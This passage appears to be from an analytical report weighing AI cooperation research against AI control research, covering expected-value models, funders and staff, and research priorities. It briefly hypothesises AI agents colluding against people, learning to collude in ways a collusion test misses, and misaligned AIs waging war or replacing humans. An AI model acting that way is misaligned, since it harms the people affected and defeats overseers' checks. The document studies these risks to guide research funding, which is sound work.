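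Multiplying the chances of avoiding each failure suits a catastrophe that either failure could cause alone. Adding the losses suits many small, separate failures, such as bad deals in a market. When both failures are rare, the choice of model makes little difference. At success rates of 0.99 for control and 0.98 for cooperation, raising control by 0.005 adds 0.0049 to the product, and raising cooperation by 0.005 adds 0.00495. Neither model covers the prisoner's dilemma case, where replacing even-handed agents with loyal ones created a new loss.

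The ranking also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, and it considers the case for conflict research stronger for people who prioritise s-risks. In the earlier example, the chance of success is 0.5 for control and 0.8 for cooperation. Here a good outcome counts as 1 and a single failure as 0. If both control and cooperation fail, misaligned AIs might fight a war that is worse than either failure alone. If that outcome counts as −1, research that raises either chance by ten percentage points is worth 0.10. If it counts as −2, the same gain is worth 0.12 for control and 0.15 for cooperation.

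This reversal holds only if cooperation research is effective on misaligned AIs as well as aligned ones. Someone who doubts that an AI trained not to be spiteful would stay that way if alignment failed should give the result little weight.

### Funding, staff and priorities

Funding for the subject has recently increased. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation. The company wrote that it had spent the previous decade working on individual models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* sets maximum grants of $300,000 and $1 million, so the full $10 million would cover ten grants at the higher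 maximum or 33 at the lower one.

*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, offers funding for research on agents that belong to many different actors, but it notes that most current multi-agent systems still have a single principal. Supporters can argue for preparing before rivals' agents become common. A sceptic can answer that researchers will learn more once there are more such agents to study.

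Laboratories also do some of the research themselves. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace*, and Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" is one of three papers that inspired the same fund, according to Technion's notice about it, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026).

The Center on Long-Term Risk is much smaller. In its plans for 2026, it sought $400,000 to reach its target budget, with up to five new hires. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, and its research director left that August. The Center cut back much of its community work because of staff departures.

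The Center's spending would be hard to assign to one side of the debate. One of its two main research agendas is about safe Pareto improvements, but the other is about how narrow training can give a single model a malicious personality. The Center also has unpublished work, funded partly by the Cooperative AI Foundation, on whether training a model on games of pure conflict makes it spiteful. That work could reduce both control failures and cooperation failures.

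The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* lists research director Lewis Hammond among its managers. He co-wrote both the paper on delegation games and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Jesse Clifton, the Center's former executive director, became a trustee of the Foundation in June 2025. Many of the estimates of how important this work is therefore come from people who do it or help to fund it. Their arguments may be right, but a funder should also ask people with less at stake for their estimates.

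It is too early to judge how much progress the funding produces. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) says that the charity's work typically takes years to have a measurable impact and that many of the projects it funds are unfinished. CoopEval shows that contracts and mediators can quickly improve results in simple games, but it assumes perfect enforcement, which leaves out a large part of the practical problem.

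Multi-principal delegation has a modest place in international research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its three headline priorities are misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight. Multi-agent stability is one of ten principles in a companion report on managing AI agents. The priorities for agents in the economy include adversarial testing of several agents working together, though these agents may all belong to one company.

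The low ranking could mean that experts consider other problems more urgent, or that they have neglected this one. Casper and Mindermann describe practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than some other practices, which suggests that useful research remains. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Where that is true, regulation or liability may achieve more than additional research funding.

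### Research that could make things worse

Critch considers research on cooperation between separately trained agents the most promising part of multi-agent reinforcement learning because it might prevent destructive conflict. But he warns that it could also help machines cooperate at people's expense and eventually replace them. In the two-factor illustration, a ten-point increase in the chance of cooperation would gain nothing if the same research reduced the chance of successful control from 0.5 to about 0.44.

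Research on bargaining could backfire even without collusion. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, sellers trained for profit got better prices but closed fewer deals. A company might still fund such training for its own advantage, even if rivals who all did the same would end up worse off.

DiGiovanni wants to avoid these effects by studying clear mistakes, such as making an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, instead of trying to change how AIs bargain in general. He accepts that such mistakes may be rare in high-stakes bargaining and that evidence from current models may not carry over to later ones. This caution limits the possible harm but also makes the benefits harder to predict.

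Research on detecting collusion is less likely to backfire, since a test for collusion doesn't directly make agents better at it. The research could still backfire if developers trained agents to pass the test and the agents learned to collude in ways the test missed.
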